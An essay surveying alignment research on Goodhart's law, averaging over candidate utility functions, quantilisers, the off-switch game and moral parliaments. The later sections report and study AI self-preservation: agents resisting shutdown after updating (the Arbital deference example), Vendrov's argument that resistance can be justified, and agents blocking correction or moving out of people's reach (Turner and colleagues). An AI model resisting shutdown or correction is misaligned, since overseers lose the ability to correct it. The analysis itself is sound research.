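The economist Charles Goodhart wrote in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to collapse when people use them for control. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) quotes a better-known version by the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." For an agent that averages over candidates, the measure is the weighted average and the goal is utility under the correct candidate. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) describes four ways in which a measure can diverge from a goal.

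In the regressional form, the measure equals the goal plus random error. An option with a very high score probably has a positive error as well as a high true value, so its true value is usually lower than its score. Every inexact measure has this problem. For example, if true values and errors are both normally distributed around zero with the same spread, an option that scores 4 is worth 2 on average.

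In the extremal form, the measure tracks the goal in ordinary conditions but not in extreme ones. A wind gauge may read too low in winds above its design range, so a rule that predicts damage from its readings can work for years and then fail in a hurricane.

The causal form arises when a measure and a goal usually rise together, but raising the measure doesn't advance the goal. For example, a teacher who alters pupils' test scores hasn't taught them anything. In the adversarial form, other people exploit the measure. The usual example, which may be a legend, is a bounty on dead cobras in colonial India that led people to breed cobras.

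A commenter on Demski's post argued that averaging helps with the causal form. If several measures rise with happiness for different reasons, faking one leaves the others low, while making people happy raises them all. Demski answered with the example of paperclips and staples, in which uncertainty alone doesn't push the AI to satisfy both goals.

### Demski's argument

The case against averaging in *Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?* and the discussion below it rests on four claims:

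1. It is dangerous to optimise hard for a utility function that is roughly right but not exactly right.
2. A weighted average of roughly right utility functions is another roughly right utility function.
3. Candidates that fit the same human judgements agree about options like the ones people have judged, and disagree more about unfamiliar ones.
4. There are far more unfamiliar options than familiar ones, so a strong search will probably find an unfamiliar option with a higher average than any familiar one.

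If all four are true, a strong agent tends to choose options that score differently under different candidates, and some of those scores may be very low.

An average of roughly correct utility functions may still be much closer to correct than any one of them. But Cross and colleagues prove that if people rate no state as perfect, a utility function that is wrong about a single state can be enough to produce the worst outcome. In their example, an agent controls two switches at a railway junction where two trains are arriving. People rate sending both trains straight on at 0.9, turning one of them at 0.7 or 0.4, and turning both, which makes them crash, at 0. If the agent maximises a utility function that matches these ratings except that it gives the crash a 1, it will choose the crash.

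Now suppose the agent averages over ten equally weighted candidates and only one of them makes this mistake. The crash averages 0.1 and sending both trains straight on averages 0.9, so the agent sends them straight on. The crash would score higher only if all ten candidates made this mistake.

A larger junction makes this more likely, because each extra switch doubles the number of states. Suppose nearly all the states are disasters, and each candidate has an independent 1% chance of giving any particular disaster a score of 1 instead of 0. An agent with one candidate can expect about one such error in every 100 states, and seven switches produce 128 states. Ten candidates all make the same error in only about one state in 10²⁰, and it takes 67 switches to produce that many states. Averaging over ten candidates therefore greatly increases the number of switches needed for the failure to become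 likely, but doesn't prevent it. Demski makes the same point more generally, calling the advantage of a mixture quantitative rather than qualitative.

The long delay also depends on the candidates making independent mistakes. Candidates learned from the same data probably share many mistakes, and if they share all of them, using ten candidates is no safer than using one.

One reader thought the agent would mostly choose familiar plans, because many interpretations of the evidence agree that those plans are good. Demski accepted this for moderately intelligent systems but saw no reason why the very best plans should be familiar. If a familiar plan already gets the highest possible score under every candidate, the agent has no reason to look further. Otherwise it will look for a better plan, and most of the remaining plans are unfamiliar. Demski admitted that the search might find a way to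 make everything better under every candidate, but an agent maximising the average isn't looking for that.

### When a harder search helps every candidate

Harder search can help, as a simple model shows. Suppose each option gets one score from each of ten equally weighted candidates, and every score is drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. An option picked at random has a 50% chance of scoring below zero under any given candidate. That chance falls to about 20% if the agent picks the option with the highest average score out of 100, and to about 5% if it picks from a million.

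As the agent examines more options, the best option's average score rises while the spread of the candidates' scores around that average stays the same, so fewer of those scores fall below zero. The options' averages have a standard deviation of 1/√10, or about 0.32. The best of 100 options is typically 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, with an average of 0.79, and the best of a million is typically 4.9 above, with an average of 1.54. In both cases, the candidates' scores for the best option have a standard deviation of about 0.95 around its average.

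This protection is weaker than it sounds. With ten candidates, the chance that at least one scores the chosen option below zero is over 90% when that option is the best of 100, and a little under half when it is the best of a million. These figures assume that all ten candidates have equal weight. If one has a weight of 0.01 and the other nine share the rest equally, the unlikely candidate scores the best of a million options below zero about 44% of the time, which is hardly better than chance.

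The result is very different if options that are good for the other candidates tend to be bad for the tenth. In the next table, the ten candidates again have equal weights and the first nine are independent of one another, but the tenth is correlated with each of them.

| Correlation between the tenth candidate and each of the others | Tenth candidate's expected score, best of 100 | Tenth candidate's expected score, best of a million | Each other candidate's expected score, best of a million |
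|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.39 | 2.69 | 1.56 |
| 0 | 0.79 | 1.54 | 1.54 |
| −0.11 | 0 | 0 | 1.53 |
| −0.2 | −0.79 | −1.54 | 1.54 |
| −0.33 | −2.51 | −4.86 | 1.62 |

In the last two rows, searching a million options instead of 100 makes the tenth candidate about twice as badly off. The other nine do about equally well in every row, so their scores would not reveal the problem.

The candidate loses from a harder search if the correlation between its preferences and everyone else's is below −1/9, which is minus one divided by the trade-off rate. For a candidate with a weight of 0.01, the threshold is about −0.01, so an unlikely candidate loses even if its preferences conflict only very slightly with everyone else's.

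Such conflicts are likely to grow as an agent improves. At first, many changes may be good under every candidate, such as mending the leaks in the towns' water pipes. Once the agent has made them all, it is on the Pareto frontier and only trade-offs are left. The outcome may therefore get better under a given candidate in the early stages of optimisation and worse in the later ones.

### Heavy tails

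Extreme scores are very rare in a normal distribution. In *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* (2023), Drake Thomas and Thomas Kwa point out that of the values at least 4 standard deviations above the mean, fewer than 1% are at least 5 above it. If a total is the sum of several normally distributed scores, a very high total most likely comes from all of them being fairly high. In a heavy-tailed distribution, such as that of wealth or city sizes, extreme values are much more common, so a very high total most likely comes from one enormous score, with the rest ordinary.

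Thomas and Kwa study a measure that is the sum of a true value and an independent error. If the error has lighter tails than an exponential distribution and the true value has no upper limit, pushing the measure ever higher raises the expected true value without limit. If the error has a heavy tail and the true value's tail is sufficiently lighter, the expected true value rises at first, then falls back to that of an option chosen at random, which they call catastrophic Goodhart.

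El-Mhamdi and Hoang find a similar pattern and estimate how strongly a measure can be optimised before it becomes unsafe. They suggest that when errors follow a power law, a measure that has a 0.99 correlation with the goal can safely be used to pick out the top 14% of options, but not a smaller share. Picking the top 1% safely would require a correlation of 0.99995.

In both models, the error is independent of the true value, so very strong optimisation does, on average, no better or worse than choosing at random. El-Mhamdi and Hoang also construct a case in which the errors have heavier tails for worse options. Maximising the measure then makes the expected true value fall without limit, even though the measure is right on average for every level of true value.

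A simulation illustrates the danger with a system that recommends content to a user whose tastes drift towards whatever they have already seen. The measure of the user's satisfaction underestimates this drift but still has a correlation of 0.8 with their true satisfaction. Out of 100,000 versions of the system, the best for the user scored 56,539 on true satisfaction, while the version that scored highest on the measure scored only 986.

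El-Mhamdi and Hoang also note that an average of several measures has a tail as heavy as that of the heaviest-tailed error among them. The same is true of a weighted average over candidates. Suppose nine of ten equally weighted candidates have normally distributed scores, as before, but the tenth gives one option in x³ a score above x, for any x greater than 1. In a search of 100 options, the tenth candidate's highest score is about 4.6, which adds 0.46 to the average, so the other nine still strongly influence the choice. In a search of a million, its highest score is about 100, which adds 10 points, while the other nine together rarely add more than 1.5. The agent then chooses almost entirely by the tenth candidate's standards, and the chosen option scores below zero under each of the others nearly half the time, instead of 5%.

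This is fanaticism again, but here the agent found the enormous score by looking at enough options, not because anyone proposed a theory with enormous stakes. Bounded scales would prevent this, but they also weaken objections to catastrophes. The search method may matter too. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) shows that picking the best of a limited number of samples avoids the severe form of the problem for one class of heavy-tailed rewards.

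### Would accurate beliefs solve the problem?

An agent that knew how large its errors were could allow for them. Suppose the true values of a familiar and a strange option both come from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. The familiar option has a measured score of 3 with an error variance of 0.25, and the strange one has a measured score of 4 with an error variance of 4. Dividing each score by one plus its error variance gives the expected true value, which is 2.4 for the familiar option and 0.8 for the strange one. The agent should therefore choose the familiar option, although its measured score is lower.

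The *AISC team report* (2023), by a group at the AI Safety Camp research programme, shows that this works in general. If an agent's beliefs about values and errors are ideal, the option it rates highest is worth, on average, what the agent expects, so the regressional form of Goodhart's law disappears. The group also simulated errors whose typical size varies from one action to another. Actions with extremely high scores mostly had large errors, and a moderately high score was a better sign of a good action.

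But the group doubts that a real agent could have ideal beliefs. It would have to maximise an average based on approximate beliefs, which is another imperfect measure, so Goodhart's law applies again at this second level. Adding beliefs about how wrong those beliefs might be only creates a third level with the same problem.

Demski suggests aiming for calibration instead. An agent is calibrated if the options it values at 0.9 turn out to be worth 0.9 on average, and likewise at every other level. If the options it values above 0.99 turn out to be worth only 0.5 on average, a calibrated learner lowers its estimates for all of them and then prefers options it values at about 0.989. Probabilistic reasoning doesn't guarantee calibration, because an agent that starts with the wrong set of possibilities can update its beliefs correctly after every observation and still be wrong in the same direction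 each time.

Calibration comes from experience, so it works against the regressional form of Goodhart's law but not the extremal form. An agent that has seen thousands of ordinary options can learn how far to trust its scores for them, but not for a kind of option it has never tried.

Even perfect calibration wouldn't protect against the −5 under the tenth candidate in the opening example. If each of the ten candidates really has a one-in-ten chance of being correct, the option that averages 0.4 really is worth 0.4 in expectation, and the agent has knowingly accepted a 10% chance of −5.

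### When every candidate leaves something out

Demski argues that even this defence of averaging usually needs realisability, the assumption that the correct utility function is among the candidates. He doubts that assumption because an agent is a small part of the world, so the world is more complicated than any set of possibilities the agent can consider. People also may not have a utility function at all, in which case no candidate would be correct. Without realisability, an agent's beliefs may keep swinging back and forth as evidence comes in and never settle.

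Armstrong replied that he makes the assumption true by definition. He defines the correct utility function as whatever a specified procedure constructs from a person's preferences, so a large enough set of candidates must contain it. This avoids the logical problem, but people can still care about something the procedure misses.

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a world in which people care about several attributes and always prefer more of each. Resources are limited, and raising any attribute uses some of them. A robot's utility function includes only some of the attributes. The paper proves that if the robot's optimisation settles on a final state, every omitted attribute is at its lowest possible value in that state.

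To prove this, suppose an unmentioned attribute were still above its minimum in the final state. The robot could lower it slightly without lowering its score and use the freed resources to raise an attribute that the score does count. It would then score higher, so that state couldn't have been the final one.

Their example is a platform that recommends content. The designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community wellbeing, and the squares of these four quantities can add up to at most 100. True utility is their sum, so the best state has 5 of each, for a total of 20. Suppose the system maximises only revenue and engagement quality, and no quantity can go below zero. The platform ends up with about 7.1 of each of those two and none of the others, for a total of 14.1. If the platform started at 3, 3, 6 and 6, a total of 18, the designers would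 have done better to leave the system off.

A weighted average doesn't protect an attribute that every candidate omits, because the average omits it too. Adding candidates helps only if one of them includes the missing attribute.

The theorem doesn't show that minimising an attribute is always harmful, so Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell add a condition they call compactness. Roughly, it means that if you push the world far enough in any direction, the result is either impossible or worse than any level you choose. They prove that when this holds, optimisation causes unlimited harm if the unmentioned attributes can fall low enough.

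Neth argues that this condition is both too weak and too strong. It is too weak because the attributes may not be able to fall that far. In Neth's example, happiness x and beauty y cannot go below zero, and resources limit them to 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20. True utility is x + y. An agent that counts only happiness ends up with 4.25 of happiness and no beauty. If it started with 2 of each, it has raised true utility from 4 to 4.25. The condition is too strong because it excludes every utility function with a lowest possible value, and optimisation can do harm even when there is a limit to how bad things can get.

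Neth proposes two replacements. Minimal Balance requires that, in every state where true utility is highest, at least one unmentioned attribute is above its minimum. An agent that ignores those attributes then can't reach the best possible state, though it may still improve on the present. Actual Balance requires that some unmentioned attribute is above its minimum today, and that any state in which it is at its minimum is worse than today's. Maximising the measure then eventually leaves people worse off than doing nothing. A world that starts with 3 of happiness and 3 of beauty satisfies Actual Balance, because its true utility falls from 6 to 4.25.

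Both assumptions are easier to believe than compactness. To accept Actual Balance, we only need to believe that the world already contains a reasonable amount of something important that we can't measure. But Neth's results concern the final state and don't show how soon things start to get worse.

The same example can show how much weight a value needs once some candidate includes it. Suppose every candidate values happiness, but only candidates with a combined weight of w also value beauty, and they value the two equally. The agent then maximises x + wy.

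| Combined weight of the candidates that value beauty | Happiness | Beauty | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.25 | 0 | 4.25 |
| 0.05 | 4.25 | 0 | 4.25 |
| 0.1 | 4.18 | 0.86 | 5.05 |
| 0.25 | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| 0.5 | 3.74 | 2.74 | 6.47 |
| 1 | 3.32 | 3.32 | 6.64 |

At a weight of 0.05, the agent treats beauty as it would if no candidate had included it. It gives beauty something only when the weight is above 1/19, or about 0.053. If the world started with 3 of each, the weight would have to be above 0.25 before the agent did any good.

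A commenter on Thomas and Kwa's post objected that every improvement in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model uses up resources, whereas some real improvements are free. For example, someone sleeping on the floor for no reason can move to the bed and be better off in every way. This is a fair criticism of the model as a description of today's world, but it matters less for a very strong optimiser, which would soon run out of free improvements.

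### What if the agent knows its measure is wrong?

In *All I know is Goodhart*, Armstrong considers an agent that knows only that its measure differs from the true utility function. Call the measure V, the true utility U and the difference W, so that U = V + W. If the agent considers each possible error exactly as likely as its opposite, the errors cancel out:

½(V + W) + ½(V − W) = V

The agent therefore maximises V, just as it would if it were certain that V was correct. Uncertainty gives it no reason for caution, however large the errors might be.

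Armstrong answers that we know more than this. People who worry about Goodhart's law think that maximising the measure would make things worse, and this breaks the symmetry. His example is a factory that is supposed to make nails but counts straight pieces of metal. Here U is the number of nails, V is the number of pieces of metal, and V − W equals 2V − U, twice the number of pieces minus the number of nails. Nobody would want to maximise that, so the agent shouldn't consider it as likely as the real goal.

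He turns this into a constraint on the agent's beliefs. Suppose the designers tell the agent that, by the true standard, maximising V is worse than some default policy such as doing nothing. The agent can then rule out every error that would make maximising V the better policy. The remaining errors no longer cancel out, so the agent doesn't simply maximise V. The constraint also becomes stricter as the agent becomes more powerful, because the further the agent can push V above its default level, the larger the hidden loss must be for the default to be better.

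One reader objected that the agent would find a different extreme policy. Suppose doing nothing scores 0 on the measure and has no error, while policies A and B score 100 and 99, each with an error that is equally likely to be +150 or −150. The agent prefers A. If it learns that A is worse than doing nothing, then A's error must be −150 and its true value −50. But if the errors of A and B are unrelated, B still has an expected value of 99, so the agent chooses B. It would do nothing only if it knew that the two policies probably went wrong in the same way, in which case B would be worth about −51. Knowing that Goodhart's law exists therefore helps only if the agent also knows which policies are likely to go wrong together.

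### Limiting the search

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) argues that a sufficiently capable agent with almost any fixed objective defined over outcomes will tend to cause a catastrophe. A weighted average whose weights have stopped changing is such an objective. To prevent the catastrophe through the objective alone, designers would have to provide an impractically large amount of information about what people want. If a stronger search causes the harm, they could limit the search instead.

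In Marklund and colleagues' model, incompetent behaviour is harmless. A humanoid robot that moves at random falls over, while a superintelligent robot that maximises a random objective might rearrange the whole world. They prove that, between these extremes, the right limit on an agent's capability both avoids catastrophe and produces valuable results. That limit is hard to find. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) also calls for a limit on optimisation, but argues that nobody can tell in advance where the breaking point is.

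Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed the quantiliser as a way to limit a search without knowing where it would go wrong. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) introduces it with the example of an agent told to make money on the stock market, whose goal takes no account of whether it causes a crash. A quantiliser starts from a base distribution of actions that the designers consider fairly safe, such as those a person might take in the same situation. It ranks these actions by score and picks at random from the top fraction q of the distribution, rather than always choosing the action with the highest score.

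This makes any action at most 1/q times as likely as in the base distribution. Suppose one action in a million, under the base distribution, is like the one that scored 1 under nine candidates and −5 under the tenth. An agent that maximises the average takes such an action whenever it finds one with the highest average score. A quantiliser with q = 1% takes one, on average, at most once in 10,000 decisions. This guarantee doesn't depend on the scores being right, so it holds even if the harm is to something that no candidate includes.

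The guarantee depends on the base distribution. A reader of Demski's post objected that even the best 1% of all possible arrangements of the Earth's atoms would be mostly worthless. Demski replied that a quantiliser samples actions rather than arrangements of atoms, and that a robot sending random commands to its motors is unlikely to push the world toward any particular state. Small risks also accumulate over many decisions: if each carries a one in 10,000 risk of disaster, the chance of at least one disaster in 10,000 decisions is 63%.

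A quantiliser also gives up some of the benefit of a harder search. In the model with ten independent, normally distributed candidates, a random choice from the top 1% has an average score of about 0.84, compared with 1.54 for the best of a million. The random choice does worse under every candidate, scoring below zero under a given one about 19% of the time instead of 5%. But if the tenth candidate has a correlation of −0.33 with each of the others, the expected score under that candidate is −2.7 with the quantiliser and −4.9 with the best of a million.

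Demski likes that, with quantilisers, we can safely allow more optimisation as we become more certain about the utility function. To him this suggests that only a perfect description of our uncertainty would justify unlimited optimisation.

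## Does the chance to learn or ask remove the problem?

The agents in the examples so far acted on fixed weights. A real agent could ask people what they care about or watch what they do, then change its weights before it chooses. If it learned that wild animals matter as much as people, it would have no reason to flood the valley. Whether it tries to find out depends on how much the answer is worth to it.

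### The value of an answer

The value of information is the expected value of choosing after getting an answer, minus the expected value of choosing now. In the reservoir example, flooding the valley now averages 50.4. Suppose the agent could find out for certain whether wild animals matter as much as people. There is a 90% chance that they don't, and then it floods the valley and scores 56, and a 10% chance that they do, and then it leaves the valley alone and scores 50. The average is 0.9 × 56 + 0.1 × 50 = 55.4, which is 5 points more than choosing now. If asking lowers the score by one point under every candidate, the agent should ask.

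The table shows what happens as the weight of the candidate that values animals falls.

| Weight | Choice without asking | Value of a certain answer | Choice if asking costs 1 point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | Leave it alone | 4.2 | Ask |
| 0.1 | Flood | 5 | Ask |
| 0.05 | Flood | 2.5 | Ask |
| 0.02 | Flood | 1 | Either |
| 0.01 | Flood | 0.5 | Flood without asking |

If it can't ask, the agent spares the valley only when this weight is above about 0.107. If asking loses one point, the threshold drops to 0.02, and if it loses a tenth of a point, the threshold drops to 0.002. Asking helps because the agent now compares the possible loss with the points lost by asking, instead of with everything the other candidates would gain. But it still multiplies the possible loss by the candidate's weight, so below some weight it destroys the valley without asking.

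Answers are also less valuable when they may be wrong. MacAskill and colleagues describe a foundation with $10 million to give away. It can buy 100,000 years of healthy human life by preventing malaria, or it can fund campaigns to free hens from cages. Its leader is 99% sure that freeing hens has no value, but gives 1% credence to a view on which the campaigns are worth 3.8 million years of healthy life. The campaigns' expected value is therefore 38,000 years, so she would choose malaria prevention. If she could learn for certain which view is right, she would have a 1% chance of switching to the campaigns and gaining an extra 3.7 million years. A certain answer would therefore be worth 37,000 years, or $3.7 million at the malaria charity's price of $100 a year.

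If she expects the philosophical literature to be right 90% of the time, consulting it is worth about $2.3 million, and at 75% it is worth about $300,000. At 70% it is worth nothing, because even a conclusion in favour of the hens would not raise her credence enough to change her choice.

### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) began the formal case that uncertainty about values makes a machine defer to people. It models a robot that is designed to maximise a person's utility but is uncertain how much an action would be worth to her. The robot can act at once, switch itself off for a utility of zero, or propose the action and wait while she decides whether to switch it off. If she always allows good actions and stops bad ones, waiting is never worse than the other options, and it is strictly better if the robot assigns some probability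 to the action being good and some to its being bad.

If U is the value of the action to the person, the advantage of waiting over the best alternative is

min(P(U > 0) × E[U | U > 0], P(U < 0) × E[−U | U < 0])

where P is a probability and E is an average. This is the smaller of the good the robot expects the action to do and the harm it expects the action to do, each multiplied by its probability. For flooding the valley, the two are 0.9 × 6 = 5.4 and 0.1 × 50 = 5, so waiting is worth 5 points, the same as a certain answer.

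The robot has less reason to ask first as it becomes more confident that acting is good. *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) discusses an example by Stuart Russell, one of the game's inventors, in which a robot considers booking an expensive hotel for Alice. If the robot thinks every value from −40 to 60 is equally likely for the booking, booking outright is worth 10 on average and asking first is worth 18. If the range is −10 to 90, booking outright is worth 40 and asking first is worth 40.5.

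People also make mistakes. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't offer the toddler an off switch. They model a person who errs more often when less is at stake, and find that the robot waits only if it is uncertain enough to make up for her errors. Designers can't solve this by making the robot as uncertain as possible, because it then couldn't tell which actions are worth proposing. This uncertainty loses more value when the robot has more actions to choose from, as a stronger agent would.

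### Neth's objections

Neth argues that even rare misleading answers can remove the incentive to defer. Suppose Rob thinks the hotel is worth between −10 and 90 to Alice, but Alice's answer is wrong with probability ε, perhaps because Rob mishears her or because she is deceiving herself. If Rob asks and obeys the answer, the expected value is

0.9 × (1 − ε) × 45 − 0.1 × ε × 5 = 40.5 − 41ε

This falls below 40 when ε is more than about 1.2%, so Rob then books the hotel without asking.

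Deferring therefore differs from learning because it requires the robot to obey the answer, which a robot that only wants to learn can ignore. At an error rate of 2%, Rob wouldn't mind hearing Alice's opinion but would book the hotel whatever she said.

For the valley, the result of the same calculation depends heavily on the weights. If the candidate that values animals has a weight of 0.1, the agent defers unless people answer wrongly more than 48% of the time. If the weight is 0.01, the agent stops deferring when people answer wrongly about 8% of the time, even if asking is free.

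Neth accepts that ignoring people can be rational for an agent with sensible initial beliefs. But the game was supposed to free designers from specifying human values correctly. If deference depends on the agent's initial weights, designers have to get those weights right instead, which may be just as hard.

Some agents might not want to learn. I. J. Good proved in 1967 that free information never lowers expected value for an agent that maximises expected utility and is certain to update its beliefs correctly. An agent that gives extra weight to bad outcomes may refuse free information because it might be misleading. Designers who use risk weighting to make an agent more careful could therefore make it less willing to ask. A real agent also has reason to doubt that it will always update correctly, since exact updating is computationally intractable. Neth argues that any such doubt creates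 some situation in which the agent should refuse free information.

*The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) finds that an AI with private information may avoid being switched off even when it is helping a perfectly rational person. Letting the two exchange a limited amount of information can make the AI defer to the person less.

None of this shows that failures to defer would be common. Neth replies that a single failure could be irreversible, for example if a plan to stop climate change permanently turned the sky orange. Neth adds that people mislead others about their preferences too often for us to assume that failures would be rare.

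### Maxwell and Demski

In the comments on *Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?*, John Maxwell argued that an agent able to ask questions would avoid most of the trouble Demski described. He compared the initial set of candidate utility functions to a net with the correct one somewhere inside it. The agent tightens the net by asking questions until the remaining candidates agree about the choices it will face soon or no question can tell them apart. If they later disagree in an unfamiliar situation, it starts asking again. Maxwell thought that if even one plausible candidate rated a plan very low, asking people about that plan would be very valuable.

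Maxwell also suggested that the candidates, between them, need only rule out whatever the correct one rules out. An agent could go further and look for objections that don't follow from any of its candidates. Maxwell imagined that someone caring for a pet alien thinks of an unusual way to make it extremely happy. Before trying the idea, the carer should try to construct a new candidate that fits everything known about the alien and implies that the idea would accidentally kill it.

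Maxwell is right that a candidate account of human values that is too unlikely to stop a plan may still be likely enough to justify asking about it. But it has to be more than barely plausible. In the valley example, a loss of 50 points on a candidate with a weight of 0.01 is an expected loss of only half a point, which isn't enough to justify a question that lowers the score by one point.

Demski agreed that the agent would investigate, but said it would do so only up to a point. It wouldn't use the resources of a whole galaxy to learn ever finer details of human preferences, or take every human apart atom by atom to discover them. Eventually, the downsides of further investigation would outweigh the benefits, and the agent would then optimise hard for whatever mixture of candidates remained.

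The value of asking more people can fall very quickly. Suppose the agent in the valley can ask people one at a time whether wild animals matter, and each independently gives the right answer 90% of the time. The first answer is worth about 4 points. If it is no, the weight of the candidate that values animals falls from 0.1 to about 0.012. A yes from the next person would only raise it back to 0.1, and the agent floods the valley at that weight, so asking just one more person is worth nothing. A plan to ask two more people is worth about 0.4 points, because two yeses would change the decision. If asking them would lose the agent more than 0.4 points, it floods the valley while still giving a 1.2% chance to the view that flooding it is a catastrophe.

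Maxwell was inclined to say that an agent should simply maximise the average once it has learned everything it can and knows how reliable its beliefs are. He suggested that the agent could also help people become better at judging its plans. He also suggested forbidding any plan with at least a 5% chance of falling below some level of utility, though he disliked having to choose two arbitrary numbers.

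### Differences that no evidence can settle

Some differences between candidates might remain even if every question were free. The AI Alignment Forum's entry on moral uncertainty, edited by Eliezer Yudkowsky and others, gives the example of an agent whose correct utility function depends on a coin toss. The coin landed inside a sealed box, and explosives then destroyed it. If it came up heads, the correct utility function is U₁, and if it came up tails, it is U₂. If the agent thinks it can never find out how the coin landed, it acts exactly as if it were certain that the correct utility function is

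0.5 × U₁ + 0.5 × U₂

Uncertainty about values therefore affects behaviour in a distinctive way only if some conceivable observation could resolve it. Otherwise, the agent has no reason to investigate or ask anyone. For example, an agent that values cake at €8 if Lee Harvey Oswald shot John F. Kennedy, and at €10 if Kennedy shot Oswald, has a reason to study history.

Designers therefore have to decide what counts as evidence about values. They might tell the agent that people's considered judgements are evidence about whether wild animals matter. If they don't, and the agent treats those judgements as irrelevant, it will never have a reason to consult anyone about the animals, so it will keep their weight at 0.1 and flood the valley.

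Even if people's judgements do count, the agent may stop deferring once it has learned from them. The Arbital article *Problem of fully updated deference* considers an AI that is supposed to accept being shut down because people know more about its goal than it does. Suppose the AI has three equally likely candidates for that goal, and the best compromise it can find scores 0.5 on average. People know which candidate is correct and would score 0.7 without the AI, so it prefers being shut down to acting on the compromise. But if it could study people, identify the correct candidate and score 0.95, it would prefer that to being shut down. An AI that foresees this has a reason to resist shutdown before it has learned anything.

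If the AI can't learn from people which candidate values are right, it has little reason to defer to them. Once it has gathered all the evidence it can, it averages over the remaining candidates and maximises that average.

In *Updated Deference is not a strong argument against the utility uncertainty approach to alignment*, Ivan Vendrov (2022) argues that an AI in this position would be right to resist shutdown if its candidate utility functions include the correct one and its beliefs are accurate, because resisting would lead to a better result. Vendrov therefore thinks the danger comes from a bad initial set of candidates, or from competition that favours powerful AI systems over ones with accurate beliefs.

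Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, replied that many people want an AI to accept correction because they don't expect to get the initial candidates right. He argued that uncertainty can't provide that safeguard after the AI has considered all the evidence, so designers still need a way of learning values that would give the right answer with unlimited data. Vendrov largely agreed, but thought that learning values well enough for now could still give designers more time. The sealed coin example also shows a limit of Vendrov's defence, because the correct candidate can be on the list but impossible to tell apart from the others. The agent then sacrifices it at the usual trade-off rate.

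### Keeping options open

One commenter on Demski's post suggested telling the AI that people may eventually answer questions they can't answer today. In the commenter's view, human reflection would take very little time on a cosmic scale, so the AI should keep its actions compatible with a wide range of values that people might come to accept. Maxwell similarly wanted an AI to begin by creating good conditions for moral philosophy instead of trying to build a perfect world.

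*Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization* (Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli, 2022) considers an agent that will learn the correct objective later but can't learn anything about it before then. Its best policy balances the reward it collects while waiting, averaged over the possible objectives, against its ability to pursue the correct one once it is known. A taxi driver without a customer, for example, might wait somewhere convenient for many possible trips. If the expected wait grows without limit, the agent can do no better than maximise the average reward.

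Turner and colleagues also warn that an agent may keep its own options open at people's expense. It could stop people from correcting it so that it can keep pursuing its current objective, or move so far away that they can't easily reach it.

Waiting is worthwhile in the valley because the harm is irreversible. Suppose the gains and losses from flooding build up evenly over 100 years, and people will know for certain in T years whether wild animals matter. If the agent could drain the reservoir and fully restore the valley, it should flood now and undo the damage later if necessary. Each year of flooding gains 0.06 points on nine accounts and loses 0.5 on the tenth, so it raises the average by 0.9 × 0.06 − 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.004.

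If flooding is permanent, the full 50 points are at risk, and waiting avoids an expected loss of 5 points. Each year of delay loses an expected 0.9 × 0.06 = 0.054 points, so the agent should wait if the answer will come within about 93 years. At a weight of 0.01, that limit falls to about eight years, and at 0.001 to about ten months.

Waiting can be worthwhile for people too. MacAskill and colleagues describe a student choosing between becoming a lawyer, which would let her help her family, and doing aid work that would save 100 lives. She puts 95% credence in the view that her family matters 100 times as much as strangers, and 5% in the view that everyone matters equally. On the second view, aid work does about 15 times as much good as law. If studying ethics would tell her for certain which view is right, she should be willing to spend just over 16 years of a 40-year career on it.

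The case for waiting looks much stronger over cosmic timescales. If the future will last a billion years, a thousand years of reflection takes up only a millionth of it. An agent whose plan would permanently destroy everything one candidate values should then wait if that candidate's weight is above one in a million. This assumes that waiting loses nothing but time. If waiting also brings a 0.1% risk of extinction each century that acting now would avoid, the risk over a thousand years is about 1%, and the agent should wait only if the candidate's weight is above about 1%. If there is only an even chance that people will find the answer within the thousand years, that threshold rises to about 2%.

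## Do moral parliaments and bargaining protect minority candidates better?

An agent may still have several candidate utility functions left after asking every question worth asking, and maximising their weighted average may sacrifice one of them. A commenter on *Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?* pointed out that there are other ways to combine utility functions, such as the moral parliament from moral philosophy.

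### Bostrom's parliament

In *Moral uncertainty – towards a solution?*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2009) imagined a parliament in which each moral theory is represented by delegates in proportion to its probability. The delegates bargain and vote, and the person does whatever the parliament decides. Suppose someone gives 90% to egoism, the view that only their own interests matter, and 10% to utilitarianism. Bostrom thought this person's parliament would mostly favour egoism but make concessions on the issues utilitarians care about most. The person might give part of their income to research on preventing human extinction and otherwise live selfishly.

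Bostrom, who was working on the problem with Toby Ord, called the model a kind of metaphor and didn't think it was exactly right. An obvious weakness was that under ordinary majority voting, a group with 51 of 100 delegates could ignore the other 49, so the one-half threshold applied here too.

### Delegates who expect a lottery

Bostrom's solution was to have the delegates believe that the parliament will choose at random, with each option's chance equal to its share of the votes. *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (Newberry and Ord, 2021) calls this proportional chances voting and builds a more detailed account around it. Each delegate has one vote on each motion. Before the vote, delegates can trade votes, propose new options and agree to support a compromise.

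The lottery rewards compromise because every vote changes the odds, so even a large majority gains by winning over a few opponents. In the earlier choice, candidate i has a weight of 0.4. Its favourite option is worth 1 to it and 0 to the others, the others' favourite is worth 0 to it and 1 to them, and a compromise is worth 0.59 to everyone. Maximising the weighted average selected the others' favourite. In a parliament of 100 where all the delegates vote for their own favourites, the expected value is 0.4 for candidate i's 40 delegates and 0.6 for the other 60.

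Both groups do better if all 40 of candidate i's delegates and 40 of the others vote for the compromise, while the remaining 20 vote for the others' favourite. Candidate i's delegates then expect 0.8 × 0.59, or about 0.47, and the others expect 0.8 × 0.59 + 0.2 × 1, or about 0.67.

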